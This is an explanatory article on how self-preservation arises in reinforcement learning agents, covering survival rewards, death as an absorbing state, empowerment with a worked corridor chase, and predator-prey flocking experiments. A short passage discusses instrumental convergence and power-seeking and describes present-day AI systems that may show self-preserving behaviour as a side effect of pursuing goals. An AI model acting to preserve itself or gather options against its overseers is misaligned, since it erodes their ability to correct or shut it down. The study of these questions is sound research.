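# How self-preservation emerges in agents that keep their options open: survival rewards, empowerment and pursuit-evasion games

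## The setting: agents, pursuers, death and intrinsic reward

Self-preservation in an artificial agent is behaviour that keeps it able to act, such as fleeing an attacker or finding energy before its supply runs out. A designer can produce this behaviour by rewarding the agent for staying alive, but it also appears in agents whose reward has nothing to do with survival. Much of the research on it comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns its behaviour from numerical rewards.

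*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated mouse and cat on a grid. The mouse has one source of food, in a corner, and a home that the cat cannot enter. Each step uses one unit of the mouse's energy, and eating refills its reserve. The cat tends to move towards the mouse and kills it by reaching the same square. The mouse is rewarded only for the variety of its future actions, not for eating or surviving. It still runs from the cat, which raises the question of why an agent would avoid death without being rewarded for survival.

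### The decision process

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the usual way to describe such a world. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a available in each state, the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) that state s′ follows when the agent does a in s, and a reward r for each step. "Markov" means that once the present state is known, the past doesn't help predict the future. For the mouse, a state consists of its square, its energy and the cat's square. Without the cat's square, the same state could describe both a harmless situation and a deadly one. While it lives, the mouse can move in eight directions or stay put, which gives it nine actions.

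A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The discounted return adds up the rewards that follow, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1.

The value of a state is the return to expect from there:

V(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π].

The discount factor γ controls the agent's horizon, which is how far ahead it looks. A reward fifty steps away counts for about half a per cent of an immediate reward at γ = 0.9 and about 60 per cent at γ = 0.99. Some objectives have a sharper horizon, covering exactly the next n steps.

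### Death, deadlines and fresh starts

In this framework, death is an absorbing state, which no action can leave. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define it as a state in which the agent receives the same observation and the same reward at every step, whatever it does. Only the reward matters, because it sets the value of dying, and it is usually zero. They also consider a second definition, in which the environment stops sending observations, and prove that an agent maximising its value behaves identically under both if the reward after death is zero. An agent can therefore avoid death without explicitly representing it.

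Death is almost literally an absorbing state in the multi-player game from *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025). The world keeps running until the last player dies, and until then the software turns every action of a dead player into "do nothing", freezes its health and hides it from the other players.

A learning algorithm can easily mistake the end of a training episode for death. Researchers stop simulations after a fixed number of steps to free the computer for other work, even if the agent could have continued. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning, separates termination from truncation. Termination depends on the state. The agent has failed or finished, and the algorithm sets the value of everything afterwards to zero. Truncation depends only on the clock,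 so the algorithm should use an estimate of what the last state was still worth. In the paper's example of a car race, a car that would crash just beyond the finishing line loses nothing if the race terminates there. If the clock cuts the race short, the driver should cross the line in a condition to keep racing.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) uses a two-state example to show how a deadline affects behaviour. In state A, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and it receives a reward of -1 for every further step there. An agent that knows how much time remains does best to stay in A until the last step and then jump. A simulated one-legged robot that also knew the remaining time learnt to throw itself forward at the deadline, gaining distance but falling over. Its apparent disregard for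 its own safety came from the way its task ended. When the researchers instead treated the deadline as an interruption, a robot trained only in 200-step episodes kept hopping for at least a million steps.

When a dead player respawns at the start of a game, it loses its position but can keep playing. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on 54 environments, most of them video games, with a reward for failing to predict what came next. They removed the signal that marks the end of an episode, so death became just another transition. The agents still avoided dying, because it sent them back to the opening of the game, which they could predict well and which therefore earned them little reward. A game that restarted somewhere new each time might well remove this avoidance. In Atari games with multiple lives, some researchers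 treat the loss of each life as the end of an episode. *Dopamine* (2018), a paper on a research framework for such agents, notes the objection that this prevents the agent from learning the consequences of losing a life.

### Information in a coin

The objectives that reward an agent for keeping its options open need a way to measure options, and they borrow it from information theory. Entropy measures the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone has seen it:

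H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none.

Mutual information measures how much one variable tells about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X), the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Suppose an agent lays a coin on a table, heads or tails with equal probability, and then looks at it. If the coin stays as the agent laid it, the choice explains everything the agent sees, and the mutual information is 1 bit. Now let the table jolt and flip the coin one time in ten. The visible face is still heads half the time, so H(Y) stays at 1 bit, but 0.47 bits of doubt remain even for someone who knows the choice, and the mutual information drops to 0.53. If the coin spins and lands at random regardless of the choice, the face has a full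 bit of entropy and the mutual information is zero. Variety and control can come apart completely, and objectives built on one will not always agree with objectives built on the other.

Mutual information also depends on the agent's habits. On the same jolting table, an agent that lays heads nine times in ten transmits only 0.21 bits, although the table is no worse than before. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the best case over all ways of choosing the input:

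C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y).

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes empowerment, the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later observations. It depends on what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. For the jolting table, the capacity is 0.53 bits, which the agent reaches by choosing heads and tails equally often. A dead agent's coin shows the same face whatever the agent chooses, so the capacity is zero.

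### Why a chase is a good test

In a pursuit-evasion game, a pursuer tries to catch an evader under rules about speed, turning and what each side can see. Rufus Isaacs worked on the geometric version at the RAND Corporation, with missile guidance as an early application. In 1976 Torrence Parsons moved the chase onto a graph, where players step from node to node much as the mouse and the cat do. The outcomes can be hard to guess. For example, Besicovitch proved in 1952 that a man in a circular arena can evade an equally fast lion for ever.

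The mathematics of pursuit-evasion games assumes that the evader aims to avoid capture. Without that assumption, the game can test where the aim comes from, and it is a harder test than a cliff or a pool of lava. Lava doesn't move, so an agent could avoid it by learning once which squares are dangerous. A cat moves, so a square that is safe now may be fatal two steps later. The cat also reacts to the mouse, so the mouse's route affects where the danger will be next.

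The mouse also needs to eat. Without hunger, it could stay in a safe home indefinitely, and almost any aversion to death would be enough to keep it there. Biologists have long studied this problem in living animals. *Leaving safety to visit a feeding site* describes animals that must eat before they starve and so have to switch between refuge and foraging. In *Among-individual differences in foraging modulate resource exploitation under perceived predation risk*, common voles adjusted their foraging to the danger they perceived, and danger at the food itself predicted their behaviour better than danger on the way between patches. A simulated mouse that merely dislikes cats would not reproduce this behaviour, because it also has to accept more risk as its energy falls.

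### Three reasons to run

An agent in the mouse's position might run because its designers reward it for surviving. They can reward it for each step it stays alive, penalize it for dying, or do both. *Strategic Communication under Threat* (La Gatta, Mutzari and colleagues, 2025) does both in a chase where the pursuer can learn the evader's position only by revealing its own. The evader gets a small reward for every moment it stays free and a fixed penalty when it is caught, which is enough to explain why it flees. It is also penalized for hitting the edge of the map and for turning sharply.

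An agent might also run from a pursuer because earning an intrinsic reward requires it to survive. An intrinsic reward is computed from the agent's own situation or experience, with no task specified, as in Burda and colleagues' reward for surprise. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues formally define a reward as intrinsic if it depends on the agent's policy or on the transition probabilities, and extrinsic if it is a fixed function of state and action that depends on neither. By that rule, a reward of one point per step alive is extrinsic, even though it may sound like an instinct.

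The two main intrinsic objectives here are empowerment, which rewards control over later observations, and the maximum occupancy principle, which drives the mouse and rewards the discounted entropy of future actions and states. A dead agent has only one possible action and one possible outcome, so both quantities are zero. Salge and colleagues even treat vanishing empowerment as equivalent to death. According to *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), an empowered agent should also avoid paths that reduce its later options without killing it, and its choices will depend on how far ahead it measures those options.

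The agent might also run because survival helps it achieve its other goals. A mouse rewarded for visiting the far corner every hundred steps has to stay alive to keep collecting the reward. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out Turner and colleagues' general argument that agents tend to avoid states that lead only back to themselves, because such states remove options that would be useful for most goals. The claim is about a whole population of possible rewards, so it allows exceptions, such as a mouse rewarded for feeding the cat, which should let itself be eaten. An intrinsic reward such as empowerment supports a narrower inference, from one objective to the behaviour it produces in a given environment. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) applies the idea of useful survival to present-day AI systems, where self-preserving behaviour can be a side effect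 of pursuing goals competently, without any inner will to continue existing.

### When avoidance counts as emergent

For these comparisons, avoidance of death is emergent when the reward includes no bonus for living and no penalty for dying. It should also include no proxy for either, such as a reward for high health. La Gatta and colleagues' evader does not meet this definition, but an agent can meet it if it has an intrinsic objective or needs to stay alive to do something else.

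A reward that leaves out death can still encourage or discourage it, because the steps after death contribute zeros to the return. If life brings positive rewards, the agent loses return by dying. Burda and colleagues point out that an agent that receives only negative rewards while alive will try to end the episode as fast as it can. Anyone who claims that self-preservation emerges must therefore also explain why living states score above zero. There is a good explanation for entropy and channel capacity when the agent has a finite set of actions and states. Neither can then be negative, so the dead state has the lowest possible score whatever the designer intended.

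The test also applies only to the reward. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues computed the mouse's policy from a complete description of the grid. The avoidance emerged, but the knowledge that the cat kills the mouse was supplied in that description. An agent that has to learn the danger for itself faces a harder problem.

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to maximise empowerment in Crafter, a game of gathering materials, making tools and fighting monsters. They computed empowerment over the player's inventory only, leaving out health, hunger and thirst because an agent could otherwise increase its reward by changing its own health, even by lowering it. The agents still learnt to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. Dodging alone doesn't show which reward produced it, so the researchers also trained an agent that earned one point for each step it stayed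 alive. That agent learnt survival skills too, but not the more complex crafting that the empowered agents developed. The evidence on survival is qualitative, and each illustrated example comes from a single training run.

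## Agents paid to stay alive

The simplest survival reward is a fixed amount c for every step the agent is alive. The reward stops at death, so the agent's return depends on how long it lives. This explicit reward is the baseline for judging emergence. An intrinsic objective is interesting if it leads the agent to survive without such a reward, or to do something the reward alone doesn't produce.

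### What a longer life is worth

An agent that lives for T steps collects

G = c + γc + γ²c + … + γ^(T−1)c.

Multiplying by γ moves every term one place along. Subtracting γG from G therefore cancels everything except the first term and one left over at the end, so that G − γG = c − cγ^T, and

G = c(1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ).

With a reward of c = 1 per step and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, surviving for ten steps is worth 9.56, a hundred steps 63.4, and forever 100. An agent about to die gains 9.56 by surviving ten more steps. An agent that already expects to live a hundred steps gains only 3.5 from ten more, because later rewards are discounted more heavily.

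Agents rarely know when they will die. If death is a matter of chance, the expected return becomes

V = c Σ γ^t P(alive at step t),

which is a discounted sum of survival probabilities. Suppose an agent must choose between twenty certain steps of life and a gamble that kills it at once half the time and otherwise lets it live for ever. At γ = 0.99 the certain steps are worth 18.2 and the gamble 50, so it gambles. At γ = 0.9 the figures are 8.8 and 5, and it takes the twenty steps. The reward is one point per step in both cases, and only the horizon has changed.

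*On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) defines the problem directly as maximising the probability of surviving a given number of steps. It criticises earlier work for using hand-designed reward functions with no guarantee that maximising them would produce a survival strategy. But its own objective still depends on the number of steps chosen. In the example above, an agent that maximises its chance of being alive at step 10 avoids the gamble, while one that maximises its chance of being alive at step 30 accepts it.

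### Why the sign matters

Designers often give an agent a reward of −1 per step to make it finish a task quickly. With c = −1, every figure above changes sign. Surviving ten more steps now lowers the agent's return by 9.56, so it does best to die immediately.

Adding a constant k to the reward at every step can change the ranking of policies if the agent can die. In a task that nothing can cut short, the constant adds k/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. If the agent dies after T steps, the constant adds k(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which depends on T. A positive k therefore favours policies that live longer, and a negative k favours policies that die sooner. The ranking would stay the same only if the designer also added k to the reward of the dead state, which usually stays at zero. A large enough penalty for dying can also outweigh a negative k.

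Martin and colleagues study AIμ, an idealised agent that knows the exact probabilities of its environment and maximises its expected reward. They prove that if rewards are never negative and at least one action has positive value, AIμ never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. This is because a fatal action has a value of exactly zero, while the best alternative has a positive value in the first case and a negative value in the second. Moving the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 is therefore enough to turn death from the worst outcome into the best. The theorems cover only certain death, so they don't show how much risk an agent with positive rewards will accept.

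A positive reward also doesn't make the agent's estimate of danger accurate. Martin and colleagues show this with AIXI, a second idealised agent, which has to learn about its environment. Each time AIXI survives a risk, it becomes more confident that there was no risk, because the only event that would prove otherwise is its own death, which it can't learn from. Along the path it follows, its estimate of the chance of dying falls towards zero whatever the true chance is. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. Practical agents have an advantage, at least in simulation, because they train over many episodes and the learning algorithm gets data on how earlier ones ended.

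Researchers can also choose the sign of the per-step reward unintentionally. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert from recordings. A neural network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a given step came from the expert, and the agent gets a higher reward when D is high. Two common formulas for the reward are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Both rise with D, but the first acts as a bonus for every further step and the second as a penalty.

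To find out how much the bonus contributes, the researchers removed the imitation signal by using an untrained discriminator that set D to 0.5 at every step. The agent received the same positive reward whatever it did and had no information about the expert. On Hopper, a standard test with a simulated one-legged robot, it still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learnt to imitate the expert.

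The same bonus harms performance on tasks that should end quickly. In the paper's small example, the expert walks from state 1 to state 2 and on to the goal. An agent that steps back to state 1 once before finishing gets no reward for the backward step, but it is rewarded again for walking forward, and at γ = 0.99 its return is 37 per cent higher than the expert's. A simulated robot arm that had to reach a block failed completely under this reward, even with 600 demonstrations to copy. A third reward formula can be positive or negative. It starts out mostly negative because the discriminator easily identifies an untrained agent, and agents commonly learnt to end their episodes early.

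Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by marking the absorbing state as a state of its own and letting the discriminator learn a reward for it, instead of assuming it is worth zero. Ending the episode then becomes attractive if the expert's recordings end by reaching the goal, but not if the expert keeps going.

### Standing still

Hopper's ordinary reward explicitly includes a reward for survival. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) describes a bonus for remaining "healthy", which means roughly upright, a second bonus for forward speed and a small penalty for using force. The episode ends if the robot falls over. In the version in the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of simulated tasks, a robot that falls earns zero but the episode continues, so it could in principle recover.

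Training is sensitive to the size of the survival bonus. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports a test on a simulated two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step. The scores excluded the bonus so that no setting had an advantage. The walker trained with a bonus of 1 did much better than the other two. Training got stuck on falling forward when the bonus was too small and on standing still when it was too large.

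A simple model shows why. Suppose that standing is perfectly safe, and that walking earns an extra reward v per step but carries a probability p of a fatal fall at each step. Standing is worth c/(1 − γ) and walking is worth (c + v)/(1 − γ(1 − p)). Walking is the better choice only if

p < v(1 − γ) / (cγ).

With v = 1, γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 1, walking brings more reward than standing if the robot falls less than once in 99 steps. With a bonus of 5, it must fall less than once in 495. A robot that is still learning falls far more often than that, so it gets more reward by standing, and while it stands it gets no practice at walking. With no bonus, standing brings no reward, and a robot that can't yet walk gains a little by toppling in the right direction.

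The exact numbers for the walker shouldn't carry much weight. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) repeated training on similar locomotion tasks with hundreds of random seeds (the starting values for a program's random choices) and found that performance varied widely. The three bonus settings show the direction of the effect, but probably not which setting is best.

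### Flocks from a reward for living

Being chased doesn't always stop an agent from standing still, even though prey that doesn't move is easy to catch. In a student project with two simulated four-legged robots, rewarding only the outcome of the chase led to predators that hovered near the prey without catching it and prey that waited passively for time to run out. The students then rewarded the predator for closing the distance and the prey for widening it. The predator learnt to cut off the prey's path, and the prey learnt to put walls between them. The students hadn't specified these tactics, but they had rewarded fleeing directly.

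The same distinction applies to any chase that rewards the prey for surviving. The designer chose survival as the goal, so only the way the prey survives can be emergent.

Hahn, Phan and colleagues (2019) built a clear example, SELFish, in *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Simulated fish swim at constant speed in a square whose edges wrap round, so a fish leaving on the right comes back on the left. Each fish controls only how sharply it turns. It earns +1 for each step it survives and −1,000 when the predator catches it. With a discount factor of 0.999999, surviving the maximum 10,000 steps is worth about 9,950 points, and the penalty is about as large as the reward for surviving a thousand steps.

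The predator follows fixed rules. It swims as fast as the fish and occasionally leaps forward. If several fish are close, it picks one at random and follows it for a while, so a fish with neighbours has a good chance that the predator will chase one of the neighbours instead. The researchers trained one fish at a time among ten and copied its network to the others after each episode. They used two learning algorithms, one restricted to five turning angles and one free to choose any angle.

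Flocks formed with both. For comparison, the researchers programmed a flock with Boids, Craig Reynolds's 1987 model, in which each animal steers towards its neighbours' average heading, moves towards their average position and avoids crowding them. They added a push away from the predator and tuned the strength of each rule for survival. They also programmed fish that turned away from the predator and ignored each other. The learnt flocks were about as large and dense as the Boids flocks, but less well aligned because the learning fish tended to quiver. Many of the fish that only turned away belonged to no group, which suggests that the learnt flocks did not form merely because the fish were fleeing in the same direction.

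Another check by Hahn and colleagues is less convincing. When they fixed the predator in one spot, the trained fish still gathered, circling each other as far from it as they could get. But a square with wrapped edges has exactly one point farthest from any given spot, so fish that only maximized their distance from the predator would gather there too.

Surprisingly, the fish that simply turned away from the predator lived longest, and the predator caught fewer of them per step. The trained fish had therefore missed a strategy that earned more of the reward they were trained to maximise. Hahn and colleagues suspect that they were in a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone. As long as the others stay together, a fish that leaves makes itself an obvious target, even though all of them would live longer if they all turned away. This explanation fits the training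 method, which improves one fish while the rest keep their behaviour. It also fits the way the fish died, usually after dropping out of the flock. However, the researchers offered it as an assumption and didn't test it.

### Does the predator have to be confused?

SELFish fish had a reason to flock, because the designers had given them a predator that a crowd could distract. *Predator confusion is sufficient to evolve swarming behavior* (Olson, Hintze and colleagues, 2012) had already tested what happens with and without such a weakness, using evolution instead of reinforcement learning. Each prey genome encodes a small network that turns what the animal sees into movements. Fifty identical copies face one predator for 2,000 steps, and the genome's fitness is the number of copies alive at each step, summed over all steps. This is the survival reward with c = 1 and no discounting, given to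 the whole group. Fitter genomes leave more offspring, and the predators evolve at the same time.

In the confusion condition, a predator's attack succeeds with probability 1/n, where n is the number of prey it can see in the immediate neighbourhood of its target, including the target. An attack on a lone prey always succeeds, while an attack on one with two visible neighbours succeeds a third of the time. Without confusion, every attack succeeds. In both conditions, the predator must wait ten steps between attacks.

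The researchers ran each condition 180 times for 1,200 generations. Cohesive swarms formed in 70 per cent of the runs with confusion and in none of the runs without it, where the prey spread out as far as they could. The average prey had 12.5 others close by with confusion and 0.7 without. About 35 of the 50 prey survived to the end with confusion and about 26 without. When the researchers narrowed the predator's field of view to 60 degrees, it rarely saw more than one prey at the moment of attack, and the swarms disappeared again.

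By the last generation, the prey could still see the predator, but their evolved networks responded only to other prey. Strong pressure to survive had therefore produced prey that protected themselves without reacting to danger, and an experiment that measured only fleeing would have missed this self-protection. All fifty prey were clones, so the experiment excluded the conflict between an individual's survival and the group's that Hahn and colleagues suspect in their fish.

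*Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors* (Li, Li and Zhao, 2023) removed the built-in confusion and still produced flocks. Three predators and ten prey learn together, with all prey sharing one network and all predators another. While a predator touches a prey, the prey receives −1 and the predator +1. Both also receive a small penalty for accelerating and turning. After 2,000 episodes, the average distance from a prey to its nearest neighbour had fallen from 22 to 19 per cent of the largest possible distance. Alignment between neighbours, on a scale where random headings give about 0.64, had risen from 0.65 to 0.82. These averages cover whole episodes, including the time before a flock forms. Once a flock had formed, the distance was about 15 per cent and the alignment about 0.96.

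This experiment has better controls. The trained prey still lined up with each other after the researchers removed the predators, so they weren't just fleeing in the same direction. Prey trained without predators never flocked. The predators also behaved in ways nobody had programmed. They drove into a flock to scatter it and then hunted the stragglers, and they sometimes slowed and gave up when their target merged into a group.

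It's unclear why Li and colleagues' prey flocked without a confusion rule while Olson and colleagues' prey scattered. Olson's predators moved three times as fast as their prey. Li's had the same top speed as their prey and could perceive at most six at once, which may have made them easy to confuse anyway. Li and colleagues suggest that the predators squeeze the prey together and line them up by pushing through the space. Either way, a survival reward alone doesn't produce flocking, which also depends on what the predator can do.

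No agent dies in Li and colleagues' simulation. The predators don't remove the prey they catch, and a prey that breaks free stops losing points. This matters because the prey never earn positive rewards. If capture ended a prey's life with a one-point penalty, the sign problem would come back. Fleeing in a straight line at full thrust loses 0.01 points per step, or 0.2 over an endless life at the study's discount factor of 0.95, so escape would still be worthwhile. But turning as sharply as possible the whole time would bring the total loss to 1.2, more than the penalty for being eaten. The experiment shows what agents do to avoid a recurring harm, and this would extend to avoiding death only if the harm outweighed the penalties of staying alive.

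### Fear as an evolved reward

In these experiments, a person set the reward for survival. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) let rewards evolve instead. Their simulated prey and predators use up energy, reproduce when they have plenty of it and die when it runs out, with some risk of dying earlier. Predators also eat the prey. Each animal starts with a random network and learns by reinforcement learning during its life. It inherits only four numbers, which set how rewarding it finds eating, moving, being close to prey and being close to predators. Fear in this model is a negative reward for being close to predators.

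All four numbers start near zero, and no rule favours fear. A prey with a strongly negative number is rewarded for keeping away from predators, so its reward specifies the fleeing, which is therefore not emergent in that individual. The number itself did emerge, because prey with less useful numbers left fewer descendants.

Fear of predators evolved often, but not always. In two of the five main runs, most prey evolved to find predators attractive, and these prey also strongly liked each other's company. In another run, the population split into two families at around five million steps. One relied on grouping, while the other kept more to itself and turned away from predators more sharply. The fearful family became the larger of the two between eight and nine million steps. Prey evolved stronger fear and a stronger liking for company when predators had wider mouths, which catch prey more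 easily. When food was plentiful, most prey evolved a positive reward for being near predators.

Kanagawa and Doya then replaced the predators with fixed pits. A fall took 10 units of energy from an animal that typically carried 10 to 20. In all five runs they report, the animals evolved an attraction to the pits. Food tended to collect around them, so going near was risky but often worth it, and some animals survived three or four falls. The results leave out two further runs in which the animals died out. Unlike the pits, predators chase, kill and multiply, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences made the animals afraid of predators.

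## Empowerment and why a dead agent has none

Empowerment is the influence an agent could have on what it later observes. It includes no bonus for living or penalty for dying. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed it as a guide that any creature could use, whatever its body, without having a particular task. The paper compared empowerment to money, high rank in a group of chimpanzees, and the number of moves available in the board game Othello, all of which are worth having before you know what you will use them for.

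### The definition over several steps

A single action often changes too little to be informative, so researchers usually look n steps ahead. Let Aⁿ be the sequence of n actions the agent could take from its present state s, and let S_{t+n} be what it observes after the last one. The n-step empowerment of s is

Eₙ(s) = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; S_{t+n} | s).

This is the channel capacity from the example of the coin on the table, calculated over whole sequences of actions instead of single actions. An agent with five actions and a horizon of five steps has 3,125 possible sequences, and the formula treats each one as a single action chosen in advance. If the pursuer sometimes hesitates, this probably understates what the prey can do, because a real prey could watch the pursuer and change course partway through.

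The formula only scores states, so the agent needs a separate rule for choosing actions. In most early experiments the agent acts greedily. It predicts the state each available action would lead to, calculates that state's empowerment and takes the action that leads to the highest score. If an action has several possible results, the agent can average their scores. The probabilities p(aⁿ) that achieve the maximum are used only to measure the state's empowerment, and the agent never has to act on them.

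### Why death scores zero

Suppose the agent is in an absorbing state and always observes the same thing there. Then S_{t+n} has only one possible value, so its entropy is zero. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the observation, so it is zero for every choice of p(aⁿ), and the maximum is zero too.

The result also holds if the dead agent's observations keep changing, as they do for a knocked-out player watching the rest of the match. The agent's actions have no effect on what it sees, as with the spinning coin, so H(S_{t+n} | Aⁿ) equals H(S_{t+n}) and their difference is zero.

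A dead agent has zero empowerment, the lowest possible value, but a living agent can have zero empowerment too, for example if it is locked in a cell too small to move in, with nothing to operate. Zero empowerment therefore doesn't prove that an agent is dead.

In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions has exactly one result, so H(S_{t+n} | Aⁿ) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S_{t+n}). Entropy is largest when all the possible outcomes are equally likely. The agent can arrange this by picking one sequence for each outcome and choosing among them evenly. With N reachable outcomes,

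Eₙ(s) = log₂ N.

On an endless empty grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stay put can reach 61 squares in five steps, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits.

### A chase along a corridor

A chase in a corridor of seven cells, numbered 1 to 7, shows how this works. On each turn the prey steps left, steps right or stays, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it was. The pursuer then takes one step towards it. If the two share a cell, the prey dies. The prey can see both positions while it is alive. Death counts as a single outcome wherever it happens.

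Suppose the prey starts at 4 and the pursuer at 1, and the prey has two steps. If it runs right twice, it ends at 6. If it stays and then runs right, it ends at 5, and if it stays twice, it ends at 4. If it runs left twice, it runs into the pursuer. The other five sequences each lead to one of these four endings, so the prey has 2 bits of empowerment.

With the prey at 7 and the pursuer at 4, the wall removes most of these options. The prey survives only if it stays in the corner or steps out to 6 and straight back, and both sequences leave it at 7. If the pursuer starts at 5 instead, the prey can survive the first turn by staying put, but the pursuer moves next to it and catches it on the second turn whatever the prey does.

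| Prey and pursuer | Endings after two steps | Two-step empowerment | Most steps survived, out of two | Longest possible life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 4, 5, 6 or dead | 2 bits | 2 | 5 steps |
| 7 and 4 | 7 or dead | 1 bit | 2 | 2 steps |
| 7 and 5 | dead | 0 bits | 1 | 1 step |

Empowerment falls before the prey dies, and it reaches zero while the prey is still alive but can no longer save itself. This gives a greedy prey a useful warning. With the prey in cell 4 and the pursuer in cell 1, stepping right leads to a position with 2 bits of empowerment, staying leads to one with 1.58 bits, and stepping left leads to one with 1 bit. The prey therefore runs away, although its objective has no term for the pursuer.

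A survival reward that covers only two steps can't distinguish the first two positions, because the prey can live through both steps in each. A longer survival reward can, since the prey can live for up to five steps in one and two in the other. Empowerment can also miss differences in survival time. A prey at 2 with the pursuer at 1 can live for five steps if it runs on every turn, but after two turns it can only be at 4 or dead. Its empowerment is 1 bit, the same as that of the cornered prey with two steps to live. Empowerment measures how much choice the agent has left, which is often related to how long it can live but distinct from it.

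A longer horizon improves the survival reward but eventually makes empowerment useless in this game. For the prey at 4 with the pursuer at 1, the empowerment at horizons of one to six steps is 1.58, 2, 2, 1.58, 1 and 0 bits. Empowerment depends only on the observation at the end of the horizon, and by the sixth step the pursuer has always won. Every position in the corridor therefore has zero empowerment at a six-step horizon, which gives the prey no reason to run.

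A long horizon can also erase the differences between high scores. In their introduction to empowerment, Salge and colleagues describe a maze small enough for the agent to get from any square to any other within the horizon. All squares then score the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings too powerful to find any structure in the world. In both cases the designer has to choose a horizon that suits the environment, though later planning methods make its cutoff less abrupt.

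### When the pursuer stumbles

Counting outcomes works only if the agent can choose among them reliably. Suppose the prey is at 7, the pursuer is at 6, and half the time the pursuer stumbles and stays put. On the next step, the prey dies for certain if it steps left. If it stays or pushes against the wall, it survives half the time. There are two possible outcomes, but the prey doesn't have a full bit of control because it can't be sure of surviving.

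The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972, calculates the capacity of such a noisy channel. It works by repeatedly adjusting the probabilities of the action sequences:

1. Give every sequence a the same probability p(a).
2. Work out the overall chance of each outcome, p(s′) = Σ p(a) p(s′ | a). Then calculate how distinctive each sequence is compared with this mixture: d(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) log₂ [p(s′ | a) / p(s′)], summed over outcomes.
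3. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), and divide by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1. Distinctive sequences gain weight and redundant ones lose it.
4. Recalculate d(a) and average it using the new probabilities. This average is the estimate of empowerment. Repeat from step 3 until it stops changing.

For the prey at 7, each of the three moves starts with a probability of one third. The fatal step left has a d of 0.58 bits, while staying and pushing against the wall have 0.08 each. The average, 0.25 bits, is the first estimate of empowerment. The first adjustment raises the probability of stepping left to 41 per cent and the estimate to 0.29 bits. The algorithm settles at 60 per cent and 0.32 bits, where all three moves have the same d.

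The algorithm finds the mixture of moves that would make the prey's observations most informative about which move it made. The fatal step gets most of the probability because certain death identifies the move more reliably than an even chance of life or death does, so its high probability is not a recommendation to die.

The adjustment also stops duplicate actions from distorting the score. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) give the example of an agent with a hundred actions, ninety-nine of which do the same thing while one does something else. If the agent chooses all hundred with equal probability, the mutual information is only 0.08 bits. The algorithm gives the one different action a probability of one half, which raises the mutual information to its maximum of 1 bit.

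The method requires a lot of computation because the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. In Jung and colleagues' version, the work in each round grows with the square of that number. The early experiments therefore used short horizons or sampled a fraction of the sequences, and later researchers trained neural networks to estimate empowerment.

### Credit for being able to die

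The cornered prey at 7, with the pursuer at 4, has one bit of two-step empowerment, which comes entirely from the choice between living and dying. In a sealed cell that no pursuer could enter, the same prey would have only one possible outcome, so its empowerment would be zero. A prey that maximises two-step empowerment would therefore prefer the corner to the permanently safe cell, even though it will be dead by the third turn in the corner.

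Counting death as an outcome raises empowerment less when the agent has more living outcomes. With N living outcomes, the increase is log₂((N + 1)/N) bits, which is a full bit only if N is 1. The prey at 4 has three living outcomes, so counting death raises its empowerment from 1.58 to 2 bits.

Jung and colleagues give a three-state example that shows the same effect over longer horizons. One state is a trap with zero empowerment. The values they report for a neighbouring state match those of an agent that can either stay there or enter the trap. Its empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon from one to five steps. With random actions, the mutual information falls from 1 bit to about 0.2 over the same range, because 31 of the 32 five-step action sequences end in the trap. They present the steady value as an advantage of empowerment, since it reflects a real choice that random behaviour obscures.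 But that choice is whether to enter the trap, so the agent scores 1 bit at every horizon for being able to give up all control over its future.

A greedy agent still won't walk into the trap, because the trap itself scores zero, but the credit can bring it to the edge. That is good enough if the agent's predictions are exact and its body moves as intended. An agent that sometimes slips would be safer further away.

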